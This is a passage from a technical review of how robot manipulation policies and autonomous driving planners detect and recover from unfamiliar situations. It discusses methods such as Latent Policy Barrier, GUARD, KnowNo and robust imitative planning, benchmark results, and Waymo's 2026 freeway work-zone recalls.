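|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop | 25 | 55 |
| Pick and drop, training actions recorded one step late | 0 | 50 |
| Pick and drop, gripper pushed aside at the start | 10 | 70 |
| Pushing the cylinder, after 60 new demonstrations | 20 | 25 |

The second row suggests that the recovery action does more than correct deviations. The density depends on the object's starting position, so moving toward higher density can bring the gripper to the object even when the cloned policy is useless. On the pushing task, the gain was only 5 percentage points, which would be one attempt out of 20.

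### Moving the object instead

If the object is in an unfamiliar position, returning the gripper to a familiar one doesn't help. In *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024) therefore have the robot carry or push the object back to where the demonstrators handled it. The ordinary policy then takes over.

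The method uses only the original demonstrations and existing software that estimates an object's position and orientation from an image. It marks several points on the object and, for each point, fits a probability density to the positions that point occupied in the demonstrations. During use, the slope of each density gives the direction its point should move, and the average of these directions gives a direction for the object. Far from the data, however, a density is almost flat. For a single bell curve, the slope at five standard deviations from the centre is over 30,000 times smaller than at one. The method therefore keeps the direction of the slope but makes the step larger where the slope is small.

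A second network converts the desired object motion into robot actions. It learned from the same demonstrations, with all positions measured relative to the object. It therefore receives the same input for lifting a bottle at either end of the table, so it can handle the bottle where nobody demonstrated it. The robot uses this network while the average density at the object's points is below a threshold, and switches to the ordinary policy once the density rises above it.

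In each test, the demonstrations covered one region and the object started in another. Success rates are in per cent.

| Task | Demonstrations | Familiar region, ordinary policy | New region, ordinary policy | New region, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 100 | 90 | 10 | 93 |
| Putting a square nut on a peg (simulated) | 200 | 87 | 0 | 80 |
| Moving a bottle (real robot) | 115 | 60 | 0 | 70 |

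The robot can also learn from its own recoveries. Gao and colleagues recorded recoveries from 100 new starting positions in each simulated task and added them to the training data. When started in the new region without the recovery method, the retrained policy succeeded in 80% of attempts with the block and 76% with the nut. It did at least as well as before in the familiar region.

These are large gains, but the method needs a rigid object of known shape that the robot is allowed to move. It would not suit a soft towel or a pot that has to stay on the stove.

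### Steering with predicted states

Both methods above need a direct link between familiarity and position. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) instead predicts which actions will lead to familiar images. It trains a diffusion policy on expert demonstrations alone. A separate dynamics model, trained on the demonstrations and on rollouts by half-trained versions of the policy, predicts the next latent state. Those rollouts contain many mistakes, which are useful for learning what actions do but would be harmful to imitate. Nobody has to label or correct the rollouts.

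The method measures how far the current latent state $z$ is from the nearest state in the demonstrations:

$$\delta(z) = \|z - z^{\text{nearest}}\|^2$$

If $\delta$ is below a threshold, the robot executes the policy's action unchanged. Otherwise, the last 10 of the 100 denoising steps also shift the action chunk $A$ so that the predicted state $f(z,A)$ is closer to the demonstrations:

$$A \leftarrow A - c\,\nabla_A\,\delta(f(z,A))$$

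where $c$ sets the strength of the correction. In the four single-task simulations, Sun and Song kept only a fifth of the usual demonstrations, and on LIBERO-10 they used all of them. They also compared the method with retraining the policy on its own successful rollouts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Retrained on successes | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
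| Square nut | 56 | 65 | 65 |
| Transport (two arms pass a hammer) | 68 | 79 | 85 |
| Tool Hang | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| T-shaped block | 51 | 59 | 65 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65 | 71 | 75 |

The average gain was about 12 points, and retraining on successes accounted for about 7 of those. Steering therefore added most where successful rollouts were too imprecise to copy, as on Tool Hang. On a real robot that had to stretch a belt around two pulleys, the success rate rose from 55% to 75% over 40 attempts per policy. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much by chance in about one such comparison in ten.

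Another real-world test began with both the cup and the saucer outside the wrist camera's view. In the example Sun and Song show, the ordinary policy kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. With steering, the arm tilted the camera down until the table came into view, and the policy then finished the task.

The correction has to stay close to what the policy would have done without it. When Sun and Song optimised the actions directly, without the denoising steps that keep them realistic, success on Tool Hang was 26%, about the same as with no steering. If the threshold for triggering a correction is too high, corrections rarely happen, and if it is too low, the robot can get stuck, for example just before inserting the hook. Sun and Song caution that the method corrects only short, local deviations.

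### GUARD learns which actions lead to trouble

A recovery path can be hard to find for a dexterous hand. If the fingers have started to lose their grip on a screwdriver, moving them back to an earlier pose may drop it. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward after an action, and uses it to adjust the actions of a flow-matching policy.

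GUARD has no alarm that turns the steering on. Its anomaly score, the logpZO score from FAIL-Detect, is part of the reward from which the value function learns:

$$\tilde r_t = -\frac{\log U(s_{t+1}) - \mu}{\sigma} + \bar r_t^{\,\text{task}}$$

$U(s_{t+1})$ is the anomaly score of the next state, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ standardise it, and $\bar r_t^{\,\text{task}}$ is a rescaled signal for whether the task is complete. The first term gives feedback at every step, and the second defines the goal. Because the value function $Q(s,a)$ adds up future rewards, it can penalise an action that looks harmless now but later makes the hand drop the screwdriver. With the discount setting used for the real hand, a penalty ten steps ahead keeps about 60% of its weight.

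Five networks estimate $Q$. GUARD subtracts half of their standard deviation from their average to get a cautious estimate $L$, and then uses its slope in every step from noise to action:

$$a \leftarrow a + \Delta\,\bigl(v(a) + \lambda\,\nabla L(\hat a)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the partly formed action, $v$ is the velocity from the original policy, $\hat a$ is the current guess at the finished action, $\Delta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The original policy's weights do not change.

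Gupta and colleagues tested GUARD on four simulated tasks with a dexterous hand, including opening a door and turning a pen. In a second condition, they added random noise to the hand's movements. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| What steers the policy | Normal | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 41 |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 64 | 47 |
| Value function, task reward only | 66 | 50 |
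| Anomaly score directly | 72 | 52 |
| DynaGuide (predicted task outcomes) | 75 | 60 |
| GUARD | 96 | 80 |

Neither the anomaly score nor the task reward alone works nearly as well as the two combined, which is good evidence that each supplies something the other lacks. But GUARD takes many attempts to train. Its value function learned from 800 recorded attempts and about 3,600 more with the steering on, so the method is closer to reinforcement learning than to a repair that works the first time a robot meets a problem.

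The practice for tests on a real hand took place entirely in simulation. The tests covered three screwdriver tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Success rose from 20% to 60% at turning the screwdriver continuously and from 70% to 95% at pointing it downwards with the palm facing down. With the palm facing up, success fell from 30% to 10%.

### Why the value function can be wrong

Gupta and colleagues attribute the palm-up result to the screwdriver rotating partway through the movement, which happened often with the real hand but rarely in simulation. The value function was therefore trained on hardly any examples of that rotation and couldn't provide a useful correction. This explanation is plausible, but the fall from six successes to two could also be chance. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much nearly one time in four.

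The way a value function learns also spreads errors. Its training target for an action is the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value:

$$y = \tilde r + \gamma\,L(s',a')$$

Suppose the next state $s'$ is unfamiliar and its estimated value is 6 points too high. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the target for the earlier, familiar state is 5.7 points too high. Steering makes this worse because it moves actions towards high estimates, as a planner does with its world model. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five networks' estimates doesn't help if all five lack data on a rotating screwdriver and give the same wrong value.

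Unnecessary help can also make a working policy perform worse. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) studies a method that steers a VLA by rewriting its instruction during the task. In 10,000 simulated rollouts, success was higher when the method could leave the instruction unchanged, and a threshold set with conformal prediction substantially reduced harmful changes.

### Asking which option the person meant

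A robot's data can't resolve some problems because only the user knows the answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo for robots whose steps come from a language model. For example, if the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the table, the model lists up to four possible next steps, and a program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

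Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction to determine which options remain plausible. From 400 example situations with known answers, they calculated a cut-off that the correct option's score would exceed in, say, 85% of new situations of the same kind. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.1. Two options remain, so the robot asks for help. If only the plastic bowl were above 0.2, the robot would go ahead without asking.

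In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, the plan was right in 62% of trials. With KnowNo, the robot completed the task in only 76% of trials because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses and that the person always answers correctly.

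*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption about the robot's skill. Its system samples ten action sequences from a diffusion policy, predicts the result of each with a world model, and has a vision-language model describe the results in words. The same kind of conformal cut-off then filters those descriptions, along with a "none of the above" option. If one result remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question, such as which of two holes the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy probably can't do the task, and the robot asks a person to steer the arm. The system later trains on those corrections.

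The method from Yuan and colleagues distinguishes asking a person a question, which takes them little effort to answer, from having them intervene, which takes much more. In a task where the robot puts a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 16% for a method that asks for help when an ensemble disagrees. The difference is probably in part because an ensemble can disagree about how to do something even when either way would work. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as one step of intervention, which makes questions seem to take almost no effort. Their guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen, so an error in the world model can keep the robot from asking when it should.

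### How much help is too much?

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe R2-VLA, a system that gives a VLA relevant demonstrations as part of its input and predicts how far the VLA's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted error is above a threshold, the expert acts instead. They set this threshold based on the outcomes of whole tasks.

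The threshold is chosen by running complete tasks with many candidate values and counting the failures. If the true failure rate were 20%, a robot would fail five or fewer times in 50 attempts only about 5% of the time, so such a result is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. The test has to be stricter when there are many candidates, because one of them may pass by luck. Among the thresholds that pass, the program picks the one that led to the fewest requests.

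With an expert acting at 49% of decision points, the average success of the VLA π0-FAST on the four LIBERO suites rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Handing over the same number of decisions at random gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to hand over. On the long tasks, however, the robot still failed more than half the time, even though the expert made 66% of the decisions.

The expert in these tests was another trained policy. A person who had to supply half of a robot's actions would more or less be operating it by remote control, and would probably be slower and sometimes inattentive. Liu and colleagues found that requests became less frequent as the system stored the expert's corrections and used them as examples, but the threshold needed new calibration runs after each update. A robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. It can hold still if it is gripping a cup,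 but it may have to act before anyone replies if it is tilting a full pan over a plate.

### Are familiar states good states?

The return methods, Latent Policy Barrier and GUARD all treat closeness to the training data as a sign that the robot is doing well. This is reasonable when the robot has strayed a little during a task it knows, but less so when it has already made progress. If the arm has opened a drawer and then misses the cup, the most familiar state may be the starting one, with the drawer closed.

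*FLARE* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of error. If the objects are where they should be at this stage and only the arm is in an odd position, the robot tries the action again. If the objects are in a state that doesn't belong to the task, the robot has to reset them before trying again. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) returns the robot only to the latest familiar state that keeps the completed steps. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), the VLA generates images of future stages before it starts moving, and a program later picks one as the recovery goal. This raised success on LIBERO after deliberately caused failures from 56.3% to 74.0%, but the researchers started each recovery at the right time, so the result doesn't include a detector's mistakes.

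Recovery is harder in an entirely new environment. If the walls, counter and lighting all differ from the demonstrations, every image may be far from the training data wherever the arm goes. Following the slope might then make the image slightly more like the laboratory without bringing the gripper closer to the cup. Reichlin and colleagues' encoder relies on the surroundings staying the same. Sun and Song's cup test is more encouraging because it took place somewhere the policy had never trained. That policy had learned from 1,447 demonstrations in many different places, which probably broadened the range of tables that were familiar to it.

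The assumption that a robot should return to familiar states fails when the task has changed. If a user wants the bottle on a shelf that no demonstrator used, every correct step takes the robot further from its training data, and a method that rewards familiarity will discourage those steps. In Gao and colleagues' system, the robot might carry the bottle back to the part of the table used in the demonstrations.

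Moving towards familiar positions can also be what causes a policy to fail. *ProbeAct* (2026) reports that when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed, OpenVLA-OFT typically identified the right object but moved towards an average position from its training. The paper's method checks the gripper's motion relative to the object and redirects it towards the object's actual position. This reached 74.1% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with the 69.6% published for OpenVLA-OFT alone.

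Recovery can also aim to complete the task rather than return to situations like those in past data. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a vision-language model helps define the reward for recovering. When the researchers replaced objects, such as a pumpkin with a tomato, average success was 10.0% without recovery and 53.3% with it. *ForkCast* (2026) compares the predicted results of continuing with those of several repairs, since the useful repair depends on the problem. For example, the robot may need a new camera angle if something hides a cup, or a corrected movement if the cup has moved. Both approaches still depend on a model that can interpret the new scene well enough to assess progress.

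## How do driving systems handle road scenes outside their training?

In an unfamiliar scene, a driving system has to find an acceptable plan by itself or detect the problem early enough for a person to take over. A robot arm without a good plan can often hold still until somebody answers its question, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 56 metres in four seconds, and stopping in a traffic lane creates a new hazard.

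### Scoring plans by their likelihood

Many driving planners output a *trajectory*, the car's intended positions over the next few seconds, and leave the steering and braking to a conventional controller. In *imitative planning*, a generative model learns from recorded driving how likely an expert would be to follow a particular trajectory in a given scene. The planner then searches for a trajectory that an expert would be likely to follow and that ends near the goal.

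Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used this method in an early study of unfamiliar road scenes. Their network receives the scene $x$ and calculates the likelihood of a trajectory $y = (s_1,\dots,s_T)$ one position at a time:

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal N(s_t;\ \mu_t,\ \Sigma_t)$$

For each step, the network predicts a bell curve for the next position, with centre $\mu_t$ and spread $\Sigma_t$. Both depend on the scene and on the earlier positions. At a junction, the model can therefore give high likelihoods to a left turn and a right turn without favouring the path between them. The planner chooses

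$$y^* = \arg\max_y\ \left[\log q(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)\right]$$

where the second term is highest for trajectories that end at the goal $G$, which comes from a navigation system.

In an unfamiliar scene, the model may assign a high likelihood to a path that no expert would drive. The search tends to find such paths, just as a planner tends to find actions that its world model overrates.

### Three models and two plans

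The remedy from Filos and colleagues, *robust imitative planning*, uses an ensemble. Each member $q_k$ scores every plan, and the variance of the scores indicates how unfamiliar the scene is:

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y \mid x)\right]$$

The planner then picks the plan with the best average score or the one with the best worst score. Suppose three models give these log-likelihoods to two plans that reach the goal equally well:

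| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.67 | −6 |
| B | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Averaging the three models' scores picks plan A, while the worst-case rule picks plan B. Model 3 gives plan A a likelihood about 150 times lower than the other two models do. If plan A drives straight across the middle of a roundabout, and only model 3 has learned enough to score it low, the worst-case rule avoids a crash. But if plan A is a normal turn and model 3 is wrong, the same rule rejects a good plan. Neither rule helps if all three models give a dangerous plan a high score.

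The variance is about 5.6 for plan A and zero for plan B. Filos and colleagues check the variance of the plan the car is about to follow, so choosing plan B would not raise an alarm, even though the models disagree strongly about plan A.

### Roundabouts after training in a town without any

Filos and colleagues tested their planners on CARNOVEL, a set of road scenes they built in the driving simulator CARLA. All the planners learned from an automatic driver in one simulated town, then had to handle turns at unusual angles, a busy town, hills and roundabouts, with ten attempts per route. An attempt succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation. The table gives success rates in per cent.

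| Scenes | Attempts | Single model | Ensemble, best score | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| Hills | 40 | 70 | 75 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |

The planner that uses the most optimistic model's score did little better than a single model, and worse at roundabouts. Training several models was therefore not enough by itself, and the benefit comes from how the planner combines their scores. The results don't show whether using the average or the worst score is better, because the differences are small compared with the standard errors.

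Even the best planner failed at more than half of the roundabouts. Earlier methods had scored almost 100% on a standard test that also used a new town, but that town's roads resembled those in the training town.

Even a competing planner that received the exact state of the simulation instead of sensor data usually failed when the shape of the road was new. It succeeded in 65% of attempts in the busy town but in at most 5% in each of the other three groups, which had the new road shapes.

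Filos and colleagues also tried restricting the planner to 64 typical trajectories from the training data, similar to the lookup tables that can replace some diffusion policies. This made planning about 20 times faster without hurting performance in familiar scenes, but performance was noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, perhaps because a roundabout, for example, requires a path that isn't among the 64.

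### Learning from the driver who takes over

Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crash scenes per method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but the likelihood from a single model was not. However, a warning doesn't give the planner a better path, and in some scenes the car failed to recover even though the variance was high.

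An extended version, AdaRIP, hands control to an expert when the variance of the chosen plan exceeds a threshold. The program stores the expert's trajectory and updates the models while the car is still on the road. AdaRIP resembles DAgger but collects labels only when the models' predictions differ. Engineers set the threshold using separate data to keep the share of missed problems at a chosen level.

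Success rose with the number of expert demonstrations in the scenes where robust imitative planning had done worst. In the examples Filos and colleagues show, the car drove safely and with low uncertainty after the update. But the expert was the simulator's automatic driver, which is always ready to take over. A human driver who has been looking at a phone may need most of those four seconds to react, and a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat.

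AdaRIP can also forget old skills as it learns new ones, and it may need many demonstrations. Filos and colleagues left both problems to future work. Forgetting is a particular problem in driving because an update that improves how a car handles roundabouts could make it worse at ordinary junctions, and engineers would have to retest everything to find out.

### A diffusion planner in Munich

Newer planners learn from much more data than one simulated town can provide, but they can still fail badly in new cities. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners built for nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving in North America and Singapore. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 new scenarios, many with large numbers of pedestrians and cyclists.

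This was a closed-loop test, so the planners' decisions moved the simulated car. The planners received the positions of lanes and road users instead of camera images, so perception errors can't explain the results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision, sets the scenario's score to zero.

| Planner | Method | Score on nuPlan | Score in new cities | Progress compared with the human driver (%) | Scenarios without an at-fault collision (%) |
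|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49 | 79 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36 | 86 |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39 | 89 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50 | 89 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83 | 89 |
| Recorded human | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 99 | 100 |

Diffusion Planner did worst in Munich, with a score of 21.5. It turned right without yielding and collided in one crowded scene, and it froze on an empty road in a different scene. It scored only 36.8 in San Francisco, so driving in an unfamiliar country can't fully explain its low scores. Canevaro and colleagues have not yet separated the effects of road layout, crowding and local driving habits.

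The scores in the table come from tests in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. When nearby vehicles could react, Diffusion Planner's score in the new cities rose to 49.4 and PLUTO's to 63.0, so some of the loss came from traffic that couldn't respond. The planners did this badly even though the rules were more lenient than nuPlan's. Canevaro and colleagues had relaxed several limits, such as how far the car may stray outside the drivable area, because the usual limits penalised safe human driving in these streets.

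### Does practice make a planner more robust?

The score of CaRL, the planner trained by reinforcement learning, fell far less than the others' did. Canevaro and colleagues suggest this is because CaRL trained on states outside the human recordings and because its reward closely matches what the test measures. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because the engineers of the rule-based planner had similar goals and its score still fell by almost half.

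The same planners were also tested with random errors in acceleration and steering. With strong errors that were independent from one moment to the next, Diffusion Planner's score on nuPlan fell from 89.9 to 63.4. With errors that persisted for about half a second, as a crosswind might cause, it fell to 52.9. In one example, the car gradually left the centre of its lane and crossed into oncoming traffic. This compounding error occurred even though the imitation planners' training had included some recoveries from disturbed positions. CaRL still scored 88.4 with the independent errors and 87.1 with the persistent ones.

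Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a driving system will cope with unfamiliar roads. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three planners trained in one town in the CARLA simulator and then drove in four others, where their average success rates ranged from 5.8% to 14.3%. The planner with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 kilometres per hour compared with about 11 for the other two. For a passenger, the lower collision speed could matter more than the small difference in success rate.

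Training on a wider range of cities may help too, but the evidence is limited. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a diffusion planner whose path in Singapore was 8.64 metres to the side of the recorded one. Further training on three other cities, where traffic drives on the opposite side of the road from Singapore, reduced this to 5.60 metres, which is still wider than a typical lane. This was an *open-loop* test, which compares a plan with a recording and doesn't let the car follow it, so it can't show whether the planner would have crashed.

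### A wall with a road painted on it

Planners can also encounter unfamiliar scenes in a familiar city. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs 100 ordinary CARLA routes with 100 altered ones. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ in only one way, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Across seven learned planners, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes.

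Two of the planners, SimLingo and Orion, use vision-language models. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, and Orion's from 52.0% to 46.0%. Orion's drop was smaller, but it started from a lower rate. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that pretraining on language and images doesn't alone ensure generalisation. That seems right, though they did not compare SimLingo with the same network without pretraining, so pretraining could still have made the drop smaller.

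Planners' scores fell most in scenes that required unusual behaviour, such as waiting behind trucks or hay bales that block the whole road. In the most extreme test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest planners fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. When it reacted to a wall, it tried to change lanes and still crashed.

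Poor vision explains only some of these failures. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, yet its overall success rate fell from 85% to 58%, and blocked roads were among its worst scenes. In one test, the planner TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. These planners seem to have learned how to respond to particular objects in particular places without learning the general rule that a car can't drive through an obstacle.

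A rule-based driver that was given exact object positions succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, which shows that the scenes are solvable. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended that driver to handle these scenes, so its success doesn't show that rules generalise better.

A planner that barely moves can also score higher than one that completes most of its route. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) compares a vision-language driver with a version that updates its controls more often. On long routes, the version with more frequent updates completed 85.4% of the distance but committed so many violations that its driving score was 2.96 out of 100. The original completed 12.7% and scored 5.98, largely because it stood still.

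### Thirteen robotaxis in freeway work zones

Simulated tests show that planners can fail in rare scenes, but not how often those scenes occur on real roads. Some evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless robotaxi company. When a US manufacturer recalls vehicles, it must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A robotaxi recall may require only new software.

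NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways. One of them entered a planned work zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April, after driving past signs that marked the ramps as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

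Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June. Its software update was meant to recognize work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more if a car entered a work zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

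Twelve of these 13 entries are from two days. A closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse others running the same software, so a rare scene can cause several failures before anyone intervenes. Human drivers also misread cones, but their habits vary, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

### More closed lanes, and police hand signals

The problem continued after the June update. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight further incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered coned-off lanes. The next day, a robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers,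 2026).

California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

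Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light, even though the rest of the junction looks normal. A planner trained mostly on ordinary junctions might give the light too much weight. A car might also fail to recognise the gesture, or recognise it but move off too soon.

The recalls are good evidence that rare conditions keep causing trouble for a large, experienced fleet, and that fixes for known cases may not cover new ones. They don't give a failure rate, because the number of closures that the cars passed correctly isn't reported. They also don't show that the cars were generally unsafe. Rivers reports that the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers.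 A crash record would miss these incidents, even though the road workers in those lanes were at risk.

It is unclear which part of the software failed. In its June report to NHTSA, Waymo says the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. A planning error could come from a learned policy, hand-written rules, or the way the two interact. It is also unclear whether the scenes were unlike the training data, since ordinary work zones are common.

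An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), is more specific about the failure. The cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, so the error was in their response rather than their perception. Engineers with the cars' recordings of the work zones could check whether the same was true there by replaying each scene with the cones and signs correctly labelled. If the car still entered the closed lane, better perception alone would not have kept it out.
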